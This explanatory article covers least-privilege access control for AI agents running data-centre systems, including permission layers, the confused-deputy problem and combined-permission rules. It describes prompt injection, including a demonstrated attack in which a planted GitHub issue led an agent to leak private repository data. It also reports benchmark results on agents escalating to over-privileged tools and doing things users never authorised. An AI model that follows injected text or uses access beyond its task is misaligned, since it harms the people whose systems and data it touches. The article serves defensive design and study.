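# Least-privilege access control for AI agents in data centres, and why operators keep granting broad permissions

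## How permissions work in a data centre and how an AI agent gets them

A data centre is a facility that houses servers and the storage, network equipment, power supply and cooling they depend on. Running one takes constant small interventions, such as restarting a machine that has hung, moving work off a failing disk or changing a firewall rule. People do this by hand or with scripts, and AI agents now do part of it. These agents are programs in which a language model issues commands as well as producing text. Ross (2026), in *From infrastructure as code to autonomous infrastructure operations*, describes agents that are beginning to set up new resources, respond to incidents and carry out repairs. Ross was writing for IBM, which sells software for this work.

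An agent needs permission to change systems, and somebody has to decide how much to give it. The standard advice in computer security is least privilege, the rule that a person or program should have only the permissions its current work needs. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) point out in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that organisations rarely achieve this in practice.

### One request, from login to restart

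An administrator who wants to restart a server that has stopped responding can often use its baseboard management controller, a small second computer that can switch the main one on and off over the network. Many of these controllers accept commands in a shared format, Redfish, which the industry body DMTF defines in a public specification, *DSP0266 1.19.0*.

The administrator first logs in by sending a user name and password over an encrypted connection. The controller returns a token, a string of characters that the administrator's software attaches to every later request. The administrator is a principal, which in access control means a person, program or agent that a system can identify and grant permissions to. The password and the token are credentials, meaning that whoever holds them can act as that principal. A Redfish session stays open for as long as requests keep arriving before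 the timeout runs out, so a copied token can remain useful for a long time.

The restart is a short web request to an address ending in "ComputerSystem.Reset", with one field for the type of reset. Lenovo's *POST – Server reset operations* lists eight types for the company's servers, including a graceful restart, which gives the operating system time to close its programs, and a forced power-off, which does not.

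The controller then checks permissions. A permission is the right to perform one kind of operation on one resource. Redfish groups permissions into privileges, and privileges into roles, so that an administrator can assign a whole set at once. Each account has exactly one role, and the controller checks whether that role includes the privilege that the operation requires. In DMTF's example mapping, a request to restart a server requires the ConfigureComponents privilege. Of the three built-in roles in Lenovo's *GET – Role properties*, Administrator and Operator include that privilege and ReadOnly does not. Under that mapping, the controller restarts the server for an Operator account and refuses the same request from a ReadOnly account.

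The permission check uses the requester's identity, the operation and the resource, but not the reason for the request. Under the example mapping, it also treats a graceful restart and a forced power-off alike, because both are the same kind of request to the same kind of resource. A grant can therefore allow more than the person who made it intended. DMTF lets manufacturers define finer privileges where a standard one is too broad, and Lenovo has a separate privilege for power and restart access.

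### The layers of a data centre

The management controller is one of several places where a data centre checks permissions, and each has its own accounts and roles. Another is the cluster manager. Kubernetes, an open-source cluster manager introduced in its *Overview*, runs applications across a group of servers, called a cluster. Operators describe what should be running, and Kubernetes starts, replaces and restarts containers to match. Each container packages an application with the files it needs. Kubernetes runs containers in units called pods, and operators can divide the cluster into separate areas called namespaces.

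Every layer also has some form of root-level access, which is permission to do anything on a machine, cluster or account, including changing who may do what. The name comes from "root", the unrestricted account on Unix and Linux machines.

| Layer | Who has root-level access | Example of a harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The root account on Linux, or its nearest equivalent on Windows | Deleting the files of a running database |
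| Cluster manager | An account with the cluster-admin role across a Kubernetes cluster | Deleting a namespace and every application in it |
| Cloud account | The owner of the account | Deleting all the virtual machines that a company rents |
| Hardware management controller | An account with the Administrator role | Cutting a server's power while it is writing data |
| Storage and backups | The administrator of the storage and backup systems | Deleting a disk volume and then its backups |
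| Network | The administrator of the switches, routers and firewalls | Changing a route so that nobody can reach the site |
| Power and cooling | The administrator of the building's control system | Turning off the cooling in a hall of running servers |

Most of these are ordinary maintenance commands run on the wrong target or at the wrong time. Technicians delete volumes and switch off cooling units as part of their jobs, so an operator can't simply remove the commands.

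The layers are also not isolated from each other. The management controller sits beneath the operating system. The US National Security Agency and the country's cybersecurity agency jointly warned (NSA (2023)) that such controllers run independently of the operating system and keep working when the server is shut down. An attacker who controls one can disable protections that check what software the server starts, or alter data on attached drives. Limits set inside the operating system therefore don't restrain someone who has an administrator's password for the controller.

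Permissions in a cluster can also give access to the machines it runs on. In Kubernetes, a principal with the right to create any kind of storage volume can create one that exposes the files of the underlying server. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, a container with that access can read other containers' data and misuse the credentials of system services. It therefore helps to distinguish a principal's permissions from its authority, which is everything it can bring about, directly or through other programs that act for it. Parkinson and colleagues use this wider sense of authority, and include whatever an agent can do through any credential or tool it can reach.

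### Why the right to change permissions amounts to root-level access

On a Redfish controller, anyone with the ConfigureUsers privilege can add accounts and choose their roles. Someone with only that privilege could create an Administrator account, log in with it and do anything an Administrator can. As a partial remedy, DMTF lets manufacturers mark a role as restricted, and the controller must then refuse to create accounts with that role.

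Kubernetes has a more general safeguard. According to its *Using RBAC Authorization* (RBAC is role-based access control), a principal can create a role, or bind it to a user or program, only if the principal already holds every permission in that role. Two rights, "escalate" and "bind", lift these limits, and a third, "impersonate", lets its holder act as another user. Each of the three can lead to full control of the cluster unless the operator restricts it to particular roles or users.

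Cloud accounts have an equivalent. In its setup guidance for Azure SRE Agent, an operations agent, Microsoft tells customers that the people installing it need the right to assign roles across a whole subscription, the container for a customer's cloud resources. If they used that right to give the agent a powerful role, or gave the agent the right itself, no later check in that subscription would hold it back.

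A principal can sometimes gain permissions without editing roles. In Kubernetes, a program's identity is a service account, a non-human account that belongs to one namespace. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, a new namespace's default service account has almost no permissions, and operators add roles to service accounts as required. The cluster automatically gives each pod a token for its service account. A principal that is allowed to create pods in a namespace can run them as any service account there, and so gains the permissions of the most powerful one.

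The built-in "edit" role in Kubernetes lets its holder do more than its list of permissions suggests. The holder can't view or change roles, but can access secrets, the cluster's stored passwords and keys, and can run pods as any service account in the namespace. Kubernetes leaves secrets out of the read-only "view" role because anyone who can read a service account's credentials can act as that account.

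### What an AI agent is in practice

A language model on its own produces text. Without tools, it can suggest a list of steps, but the user has to carry them out (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). With tools, the model can carry out the steps itself. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing as AI models that work with computer systems on a user's behalf by calling tools repeatedly in a loop.

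For the server that has stopped responding, the loop might start with a program sending the model a description of the fault and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a request to read the server's log. The program runs the call and adds the result to the model's next input. The log shows that the machine ran out of memory, so the model's next call is to restart it, and the one after that is to check whether the server is back. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of another call.

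The program surrounding the model, not the model itself, accesses the server using a credential. The management controller checks that credential exactly as it would check a human administrator's.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. A small program called an MCP server connects agents to a system such as a cluster or a ticket tracker. It lists the available tools, describes what they do, and runs the agents' calls to them. Developers can then connect an agent to a new system without writing custom integration code. Parkinson and colleagues cite a count of MCP servers in the tens of thousands.

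This convenience puts more steps between the person making a request and the system that carries it out. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that a typical deployment may cross several systems and even several organisations. The credential used to carry out the request may then be held in an MCP server that the user has never looked at. Parkinson and colleagues class these servers as potentially hostile, since each can use all the access its credentials allow. The newest version of the Model Context Protocol, from July 2026, includes what its developers describe as "authorization hardening".

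### Borrowed identity and own identity

An agent can get its authority from a user or from an account of its own. With a user's authority, it uses that user's credentials, and other systems treat its actions as the user's. For example, an agent that an administrator starts on a work computer can use any keys and open logins already there.

An agent that borrows a user's permissions tends to get far more authority than its task needs. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. With one common type of user token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can open. Summarising the open issues in a single repository needs two tools, both read-only. The agent's authority also depends on who starts it, so the same assistant is far more dangerous when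 started by a senior administrator than by a trainee.

An agent with its own identity has a separate account, similar to a service account, and the operator assigns roles to that account. The operator can then tell the agent's actions from a person's in the logs, and can shut the agent out without locking out an employee. But anyone who can give the agent a task can use its permissions. Unless the operator adds a check on who is asking, a trainee might get the agent to restart a server that the trainee's own account has no permission to restart.

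Azure SRE Agent uses both methods. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, every agent receives its own identity at creation, and the operator chooses between two permission levels. Reader, the default, lets the agent view resources but not change anything without a person's approval. Privileged lets it carry out approved actions directly, such as restarting containers. Before each action, the agent's software checks whether the agent's identity has the necessary role. If it doesn't, the software asks to use a user's permissions for that action, and only users with a specific administrator role can agree.

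Microsoft's identity service offers the same two routes to agents in general. An agent can receive permissions to act on behalf of a user who consents, or an administrator can grant permissions to the agent itself. Microsoft blocks some high-risk permissions for agents entirely.

### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a permission check

An operator could leave an agent with broad permissions and write in its prompt, the text that sets out its task, that it must never restart a production server. The agent will often comply, but the instruction only influences what the model produces, and the same prompt can lead to different outputs on different runs. An instruction in a prompt is no more reliable than training, and Christodorescu and colleagues point out that even a model trained never to do something will avoid it only with some probability, which varies with the input and the surrounding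 context.

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that even if a model correctly denied unauthorised access 99% of the time, attackers could exploit the remaining 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures should do better.

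The attacker also doesn't need access to the prompt. Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. Suppose an operator asks an agent to summarise yesterday's maintenance log, and a technician has added a line to the log telling any AI system to finish with a limerick. The agent adds the limerick, which is harmless, but it has followed an instruction from someone with no right to direct it. If the line had asked for a server restart and the agent had permission to perform one, the management controller would have carried it out, because the credential was valid and the operation was allowed.

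Telling agents to ignore every instruction they come across would make them much less useful. They learn how to use a tool by reading its description, which is also outside text that changes their behaviour. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to summarise one issue in a project tracker, finds that it depends on a second, and sensibly summarises both. They distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents have little reliable information about an instruction's origin. The management controller can refuse a restart without that information, as long as the agent's account lacks the permission.

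## What least privilege requires

A management controller can refuse an agent's restart command only if the agent's account lacks that permission, so an operator has to decide which permissions to leave out. The usual answer is least privilege, one of eight principles for designing shared computers that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and every user should work "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

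Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that least privilege mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. That matters for an agent, which may misread a log even when no one is attacking it. Least privilege also makes misuse easier to investigate. If only 3 of the 200 programs in a data centre can delete backups, an investigator looking into a missing backup has only those 3 to check.

Least privilege is less strict than the word "least" suggests. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" presents it as one of several design principles that "serve best as warnings". A designer who finds a violation should review it and either deal with the risk or conclude that it is unimportant. So an operator who gives an agent more access than it needs hasn't necessarily made a mistake, but should be able to explain the decision.

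Current advice on agents applies the same rule. Microsoft (2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and stated purpose, and assigning it roles that cover only the resources and data it needs.

### Four companion principles

Least privilege works poorly without some of the other principles on Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 list. One is fail-safe defaults, under which a principal starts with no access and somebody grants each permission for a reason. They preferred this to starting with full access and listing what to forbid, because it makes mistakes easier to notice. If an operator forgets to allow a command that an agent needs, the agent gets stuck and the operator soon hears about it, whereas a dangerous command that the operator forgot to forbid can go unnoticed until the agent runs it.

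Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object, including during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when an operations agent does much of its work. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If an operator revokes the role of an agent that is still logged in, but the controller keeps using the role it looked up at login, the agent keeps its old permissions until the session ends.

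Separation of privilege requires two keys for one action, as some banks do for a safe-deposit box. If different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident or deception is enough to open the lock. An operator could let an agent request the deletion of a backup and require a person to confirm it. This works only if the agent can't get the second key, for example by reading that person's saved login.

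The last is psychological acceptability, which means that controls must be easy enough for people to routinely use them correctly. Saltzer and Schroeder expected errors wherever users have to translate their own idea of what needs protection into a very different language. An operator may think "this agent looks after the web servers", but in Kubernetes they have to express that as a list of operations on types of resource in particular namespaces, which is far harder than granting cluster-admin.

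### Sandboxing, zero trust and limits on autonomy

Operators use several other controls alongside least privilege, and it is easy to mistake them for substitutes.

A sandbox is a closed-off environment, such as a container or a virtual machine, that keeps a program away from the rest of the computer. It does not limit what other systems will do at the program's request. An agent in a tightly sealed container can still delete a whole cluster if the container holds a cluster-admin token and can connect to the cluster. Operators also can't assume that an agent comes with a sandbox. OpenAI points out in its guide for businesses, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), that the software connecting a model to its tools does not provide isolation by itself.

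An operations agent could not do its job in complete isolation, because that job is to change machines that other people use. It needs what Saltzer and Schroeder called controlled sharing, where the system determines who may use each item and how. They considered this much harder to build than a system that only keeps its users apart.

Zero trust means not trusting a request just because it comes from inside the company's own network. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) summarises it as making a fresh decision on every request. This is close to complete mediation, but frequent checks don't make permissions narrow. If an agent's account has the Administrator role, a zero-trust system can verify the agent's identity on every request and still approve them all.

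Limits on autonomy restrict how much an agent can do before somebody else has to agree. OpenAI suggests looking at the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision. An agent can have a lot of autonomy with very little privilege, for example if it can restart one test server without approval. An agent with root-level access that must ask a person before each command has little autonomy but a great deal of privilege. If that person starts approving every request without reading it, the agent's permissions won't block any of its commands.

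### Measuring excess privilege

Let N(t) be the set of permissions that task t needs, and G the set that the agent holds. The excess privilege for that task is everything in G that is not in N(t):

E(t) = G − N(t)

An agent with no excess permissions still can't finish its task if G lacks a permission in N(t). Least privilege is about the permissions "necessary to complete the job", so G should ideally equal N(t).

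Suppose an agent has three tasks, with no permissions in common:

| Task | Permissions the task needs | Excess if the agent always holds all 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose a server that has hung | 2: read the system log, read the temperature sensors | 7 |
| Retire a failing disk | 3: read the disk's health data, move its contents elsewhere, take it out of service | 6 |
| Correct a firewall rule | 4: read the rules, read the traffic counts, change a rule, reload the firewall | 5 |

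If an agent's three tasks need 2, 3 and 4 different permissions, an operator who sets permissions only once has to grant all 9 for every task to succeed. While the agent is diagnosing the server, it holds 7 permissions it doesn't need, including the right to change the firewall. This excess arises even when the operator is careful, because one fixed grant has to cover different tasks, and it grows with the number of tasks. An agent with 20 tasks, each needing 3 permissions of its own, would hold 60 permissions and not need 57 of them during any one task. Overlap between tasks reduces the excess, but removing it entirely would require every task to need the same permissions.

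Counting permissions gives reading a temperature the same weight as emptying a disk. Parkinson and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, weights of 1 for a read permission, 3 for a write permission and 9 for an administrative permission. The table has five read permissions and four write permissions, for a total weight of 17. The diagnosis needs only two read permissions, with a weight of 2. During the diagnosis, 78% of the agent's permissions are therefore excess by count, and 88% by weight. The weights are a policy choice, and the researchers caution that these numbers don't estimate the chance of an attack or the size of a loss.

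Limiting which resources an agent can act on matters as much as limiting which operations it can perform. If an agent needs to restart one server but can restart any of 1,000, it has permission to restart 999 servers that it doesn't need to.

Least privilege is also only as precise as the permissions a system can express. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that pays invoices, notices that a software subscription is about to lapse, and renews it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but the renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody asked for. If the payment system treats "pay this vendor" as a single permission, the agent had no more privilege than its job required.

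The permissions a task needs also depend on how the agent does it. Wei and Xiong describe an agent that has to draft a report from approved records, either locally or by sending them to an outside analysis service. Using the service requires permission to disclose the records. Wei and Xiong count a grant that includes this permission as excessive, even if it exactly matches the agent's plan, because the agent could do the work locally without it. An operator should therefore compare G with the needs of the least powerful plan that would work. Sometimes no single plan is the least powerful. One fix for a hung server may need permission to restart it, while another may need permission to move its applications elsewhere, and someone has to judge which is safer.

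### Permission and authority: the confused deputy

Even an exact list of an agent's permissions can omit things the agent can bring about. One way an agent can get around the list is by changing it, as with the Redfish and Kubernetes roles described earlier. Saltzer and Schroeder added that a full check must also cover who can change the rules for changing the list, and so on.

Another way to do something without permission is to have a program that has permission do it. The standard example, which Hardy recounted in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in a system directory called SYSX, so staff gave it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records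 were in the same directory. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the company lost its billing records.

The user had no permission to write to the billing file but could destroy it through the compiler. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with permissions from two sources. It used the company's permission to write the statistics and was meant to use the user's permission to write the debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which permission applied to which file.

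Excess privilege was part of the problem, since the compiler needed to write to only one file in SYSX but could write to all of them. Removing the excess would not have been enough, because a user could still have named the statistics file as the destination, and the compiler needed permission to write to that file. Hardy reminded readers that any solution had to protect the statistics file too.

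Tymshare could not simply have the compiler reject certain file names, because SYSX held other sensitive files and some users might have good reason to write there. The company added a way for a program to choose between its two sources of authority, and then found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy favoured capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify a file and let the holder use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, so a user without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write its output there.

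An operations agent can become a confused deputy in much the same way. It has its operator's permissions but reads logs, tickets and messages that other people wrote. If a line in a ticket leads it to restart a server, it has used the operator's permission for the ticket writer's purpose. Tymshare's compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, whereas a language model receives everything as a single sequence of text, as Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*.

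When the coding assistant described earlier only has to summarise one repository's issues, it doesn't need about 38 of the 40 or so tools that its user's GitHub token opens. A confused deputy may therefore have far more access than its task requires. Parkinson and colleagues imagine a user with 50 repositories. If every tool worked in every repository, there would be about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, and the task would need only 2 of them.

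*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), a report by the security company Invariant Labs, shows how an outsider can exploit an agent's access to private repositories. In a demonstration, the researchers posted an issue with hidden instructions for AI agents in a public repository, where anyone can post one. The repository's owner then asked an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus model to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, collected information from the owner's private repositories, and published it in a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone could read. The leak included the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. The software asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs noted that many users set it to allow every call.

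The outsider had no permission to open the private repositories but could use the agent's. The attack did not rely on a flaw in the GitHub server's code. According to Parkinson and colleagues, a token that could only read the one public repository would have prevented it. That token would also have kept the agent from doing the user's next job, fixing a failing build, because that requires writing code.

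Wei and Xiong propose a defence similar to Hardy's capabilities. The agent's grant is digitally signed and arrives separately from anything the agent reads, and a checkpoint compares each action with the grant. Suppose the grant lets the agent send a summary to Alice, but a document contains an instruction to copy in Bob. The checkpoint blocks that action because Bob isn't in the grant. Wei and Xiong prove that text the agent reads can never widen the grant, as long as every action passes through a checkpoint and the system has a complete description of each tool's effects. The agent can still be a confused deputy within the grant. If the operator had approved both Alice and Bob as recipients, the instruction in the document could have led the agent to send the summary to Bob.

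### Combinations of acceptable permissions

The attack on the coding assistant needed private data, text from a stranger and a way to send information out. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way to give instructions or no way to get the data out.

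Meta, the owner of Facebook, later turned a similar idea into a rule. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally.

If a job requires all three, the agent should not work autonomously and needs supervision, such as a person's approval. This rule is broader than Willison's warning about stolen data because it also covers agents that change things. This matters in a data centre, where an injected instruction to shut down servers does damage without sending any data out.

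The formula for excess privilege does not detect these combinations. Suppose a user asks the coding assistant to read a public bug report, find the fix in a private repository and publish it. The task requires access to private data, text written by a stranger and a way to send data out. An agent with only those permissions has no excess privilege, but an attacker could still use the bug report to make it publish something else from the private repository. Least privilege only limits an agent to the permissions its task needs, so an operator needs a separate rule for permissions that are dangerous together.

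An agent can also comply with the Rule of Two and still have permissions that are too broad. If it reads only trusted logs but restarts the wrong server by mistake, it has followed the rule, and only a narrower permission would have prevented the restart. Meta describes its rule as a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute for it.

Operations agents tend to have all three properties. They work on production systems, they change things, and the logs they read often contain text from outsiders. A web server's log, for example, includes the addresses that visitors typed. Meta discusses an internal coding agent that changes production systems, and suggests filtering what it reads according to who wrote it. Such filtering would be hard with a web server's log, because visitors supply part of almost every line. The operator could instead let the agent diagnose faults but not fix them, or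 have a person approve each change.

Withdrawing a permission partway through a session may come too late, because private data that an agent has already read stays in its context, the text that the model works from. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose that the system keep a record of which of the dangerous properties a session has had, even after the permission is gone. In their worked example, a hijacked agent loses access to eight private repositories shortly after minute 110, and the system still refuses its request to publish something at minute 125. Such a system also blocks legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository. To allow that, the owner would have to approve an exception, or a trusted process would have to pass a cleaned-up version of the code to a new session.

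### Permissions spread over several agents

An operator might try to satisfy the Rule of Two by splitting the work between two agents. A diagnosis agent reads logs and writes tickets but can't change servers, while a repair agent reads the tickets and restarts servers but never sees the logs. A malicious line in a log could still lead the diagnosis agent to write a ticket asking for a restart, which the repair agent would then carry out. Someone reviewing either agent alone would find little to object to.

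*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to look for such paths in advance. The method draws a link from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads. If two agents can exchange messages, it links them in both directions, because an agent that hands out a task also reads the reply, which may contain an instruction. An agent's reach includes the actions of every agent it can influence through a chain of links. Agents that give approvals count too, since an agent with no access to sensitive data may be able to approve someone else's access.

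To keep the number of links manageable, Parisel retains only those that connect distant parts of an organisation. The distance between two resources is

d = F × 2^−(2D+1)

where D is the depth of the smallest organisational unit that contains both, and F runs from 1 to 2 according to how sensitive they are. If two resources have only the whole company in common, D is 0 and the distance is 0.5 before the sensitivity factor. If they belong to the same department, one level down, the distance is 0.125. For agents that share a resource, the method takes the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. The security team chooses the distance at which a link counts.

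This can identify a link between the finance department and the engineers, for example, but it measures separation, not harm. Two actions on the same server are at distance zero, even if one reads a temperature and the other wipes the disk. Parisel leaves such dangers to ordinary least privilege, and stresses that a link shows a possible influence, not one that has occurred. The diagnosis and repair agents in a data centre may work on the same machine, so an operator would have to examine the close links too.

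Limits on quantity can also fail when several agents share a job. Wei and Xiong point out that if two agents may each make one purchase, they will buy two. Suppose a service runs on two servers, and two maintenance agents may each take one server offline. If both act at once, the service goes down, though neither has exceeded its limit. Wei and Xiong propose a shared limit for the whole task, with a common record in which each agent must reserve its share before it acts.

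Wei and Xiong also require that an agent handing work to another may pass on only permissions it has, and may add restrictions but not remove them. No grant in the chain can then be wider than the original. This does not solve the problem of the malicious log line, because the diagnosis agent gave the repair agent no permissions, only a ticket to read.

### The objection that an agent's needs are unknown

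Everything so far assumes that somebody can say what a task needs. Wei and Xiong put the difficulty plainly: least privilege presumes a known set of permissions, while an agent's needs depend on a plan it has not yet chosen. They think that the principle still applies, but a critic could build an argument against it in these steps:

1. Under least privilege, an agent holds only the permissions that its current task needs.
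2. An operator can achieve this only by fixing the agent's permissions before it starts.
3. Nobody knows in advance what a general-purpose agent will need, because its tasks vary and it chooses its steps as it goes.
4. Least privilege therefore can't apply to a general-purpose agent, and the operator has to grant broad permissions.

The first premise only defines least privilege. The second, that nobody knows an agent's needs in advance, is largely right but overstates the uncertainty. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast agents with phone apps. A developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks and can list the permissions it needs at installation, whereas an agent has only a request in ordinary language, and that request may change.

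A user's request greatly narrows the permissions an agent needs. In one example, a user tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, that the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and needs nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. An operations agent's needs are usually easier to predict than a general assistant's, because its operator knows which systems it looks after. The operator can also permanently rule out some permissions, such as the agent's right to change its own role.

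The least-privilege rule that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 concerns the permissions a program has while it does its job, and does not require anyone to settle them beforehand. They separately discussed how permissions change while a system is running, and considered this at least as important as the initial settings. An operator can start an agent with very few permissions and add more when a task or step calls for them, as several newer systems do.

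Even if permissions had to stay fixed, not knowing whether an agent will need 5 permissions or 9 would not justify granting it 900. An operator can remove most of the excess by replacing a cluster-admin role with a role in one namespace, without predicting the agent's next task.

The objection is partly right. A single fixed grant will almost always be too broad for an agent with varied tasks, as the three-task example showed. Adding permissions as the agent works requires a person or program to judge each request. Overly strict judgements stop the work, while overly lenient ones make the agent's access too broad again. The agent's own explanation of why it needs more access is also poor evidence, since a prompt injection may have shaped it.

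The GitLab example becomes harder when the user then asks for a summary of the same issue. Christodorescu and colleagues note that the system could clear the agent's context and work out the permissions again. This is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned. If the system keeps the context, text that strangers wrote on the issue page may influence which permissions the agent gets next.

Revoking permissions can be just as awkward. Saltzer and Schroeder described an owner who withdraws access to a file while somebody is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file is sensitive, but cutting the user off immediately may badly disrupt their work. An agent that loses access while moving data off a failing disk could leave half the data behind.

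## What AI agents have done with access they did not need

Excess privilege would matter less if agents left it unused. Researchers have tested whether they do by giving agents in simulated workplaces more access than their tasks need. At several companies, an agent has used excess access to delete something on a live system.

### Choosing between narrow and powerful tools

An agent asked about a user's appointment could use a tool that only reads the calendar, or one that opens the user's whole workspace, including email and files. Both give the answer, but the workspace tool puts far more at risk if the agent makes a mistake. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a test built around choices like this one.

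Each of its 544 scenarios gives an agent a task and six tools, any of which could complete the task. Three of the tools have narrow permissions, and the other three can do more than the task requires, such as act as an administrator, affect many users at once or skip a safety check. Two other AI models and then human reviewers checked that each tool was sufficient, because it is sensible for an agent to use administrator access when nothing else works.

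During the test, the narrow tools can fail for reasons unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent can then retry, pick another narrow tool, switch to a powerful one or stop. Each run lasts at most five turns. Yang and colleagues count a run as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all the narrow ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were all below 10%.

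The scenarios cover eight kinds of work. Infrastructure is the closest to running a data centre and includes tasks such as diagnosing a failed Kubernetes pod. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model used a powerful tool unnecessarily. Its last column covers only those scenarios, across all eight kinds of work, in which the powerful tools offered administrator-level access.

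| Model | Business tasks | Infrastructure tasks | Administrator-level tools on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 64.3 | 83.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 40.8 | 53.6 | 51.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.4 | 51.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 32.9 | 46.4 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 30.3 | 42.9 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 36.8 | 37.5 | 42.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17.8 | 24.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.2 | 19.6 | 27.3 |
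| GLM-5 | 5.3 | 16.1 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.2 | 14.3 | 14.4 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.0 | 7.1 | 3.6 |

All eleven models did worse on infrastructure tasks than on business tasks. The average across models was 34% for infrastructure and 27% for business, and only media tasks had a higher average. Yang and colleagues suspect that models treat powerful operations as a legitimate response to a fault. Each model's infrastructure figure is a rough estimate because it is based on only 56 scenarios, so Claude 4.6 Sonnet's 7.1%, for example, represents four runs.

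Failed calls made agents more likely to escalate. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 more after trying one narrow tool, and in another 35 after trying two. A lost connection doesn't suggest that more permissions would help. Some of these switches are defensible. A person whose first two tools had failed might also try something different, and this counts as a violation in the test only because a third narrow tool remained. But an operations agent often starts work because something has broken, so it will frequently meet errors like these.

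Newer models have appeared since Yang and colleagues published these results in June 2026, so the ranking is already dated.

### Whether instructions or training help

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful. Yang and colleagues instructed three small Qwen3 models to prefer the least powerful tool, avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and retry at the same level before moving up. The models used powerful tools less often, but the improvement shrank once the less powerful tools started failing. This weakness is serious because 48 of GPT-5.2's 53 violations in the main test came after a failure.

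Safety training that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests did not reliably stop them from using unnecessarily powerful tools on harmless tasks either. Yang and colleagues tried one such method, AgentAlign. It cut the score of one small model, Ministral-8B, on a test of harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but unnecessary use of powerful tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. In another, Qwen2.5-7B, harmful behaviour also dropped sharply, but unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

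Training aimed directly at privilege worked better. The models were first shown worked examples of an agent comparing permissions and recognising that an error was temporary. They then practised on simulated tasks, with the highest reward for finishing with a narrow tool and the heaviest penalty for using a powerful one without trying a narrow one first. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model ended at 18.9%. All three trained models kept at least 95% of their earlier scores on general ability tests.

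The trained Qwen3-8B still took unnecessary access in more than a quarter of scenarios, far more often than the best models did without this training. None of the practice tasks appeared in the test, but they followed the same design, so the gain could be smaller with a data centre's real tools. An operator who removes the powerful tool from the agent's account doesn't have to rely on any of these remedies.

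### Doing things the user never authorised

The agents in ToolPrivBench were allowed to use all six tools, so choosing a powerful one was careless but not disobedient. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents also do things their users haven't agreed to. A user can authorise much less than the system permits. For example, a mail server will let an agent with the right credential delete messages, even if the user only asked which ones could be deleted.

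The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, began with 44 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. For each, they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the job, and which actions would go beyond the instruction. In one case, the user wants help with a compilation error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent would overstep if it posted a reply from the user's account. The researchers varied the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure to turn the 44 cases into 286 tasks.

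By design, the simulated computer never blocks the forbidden actions, and the agent can always finish the task without them. The agent can also ask a simulated user questions, but the user refuses any proposal to go beyond what is allowed. This resembles the situation of an operator who grants broad permissions and relies on the agent's judgement to stay within the task.

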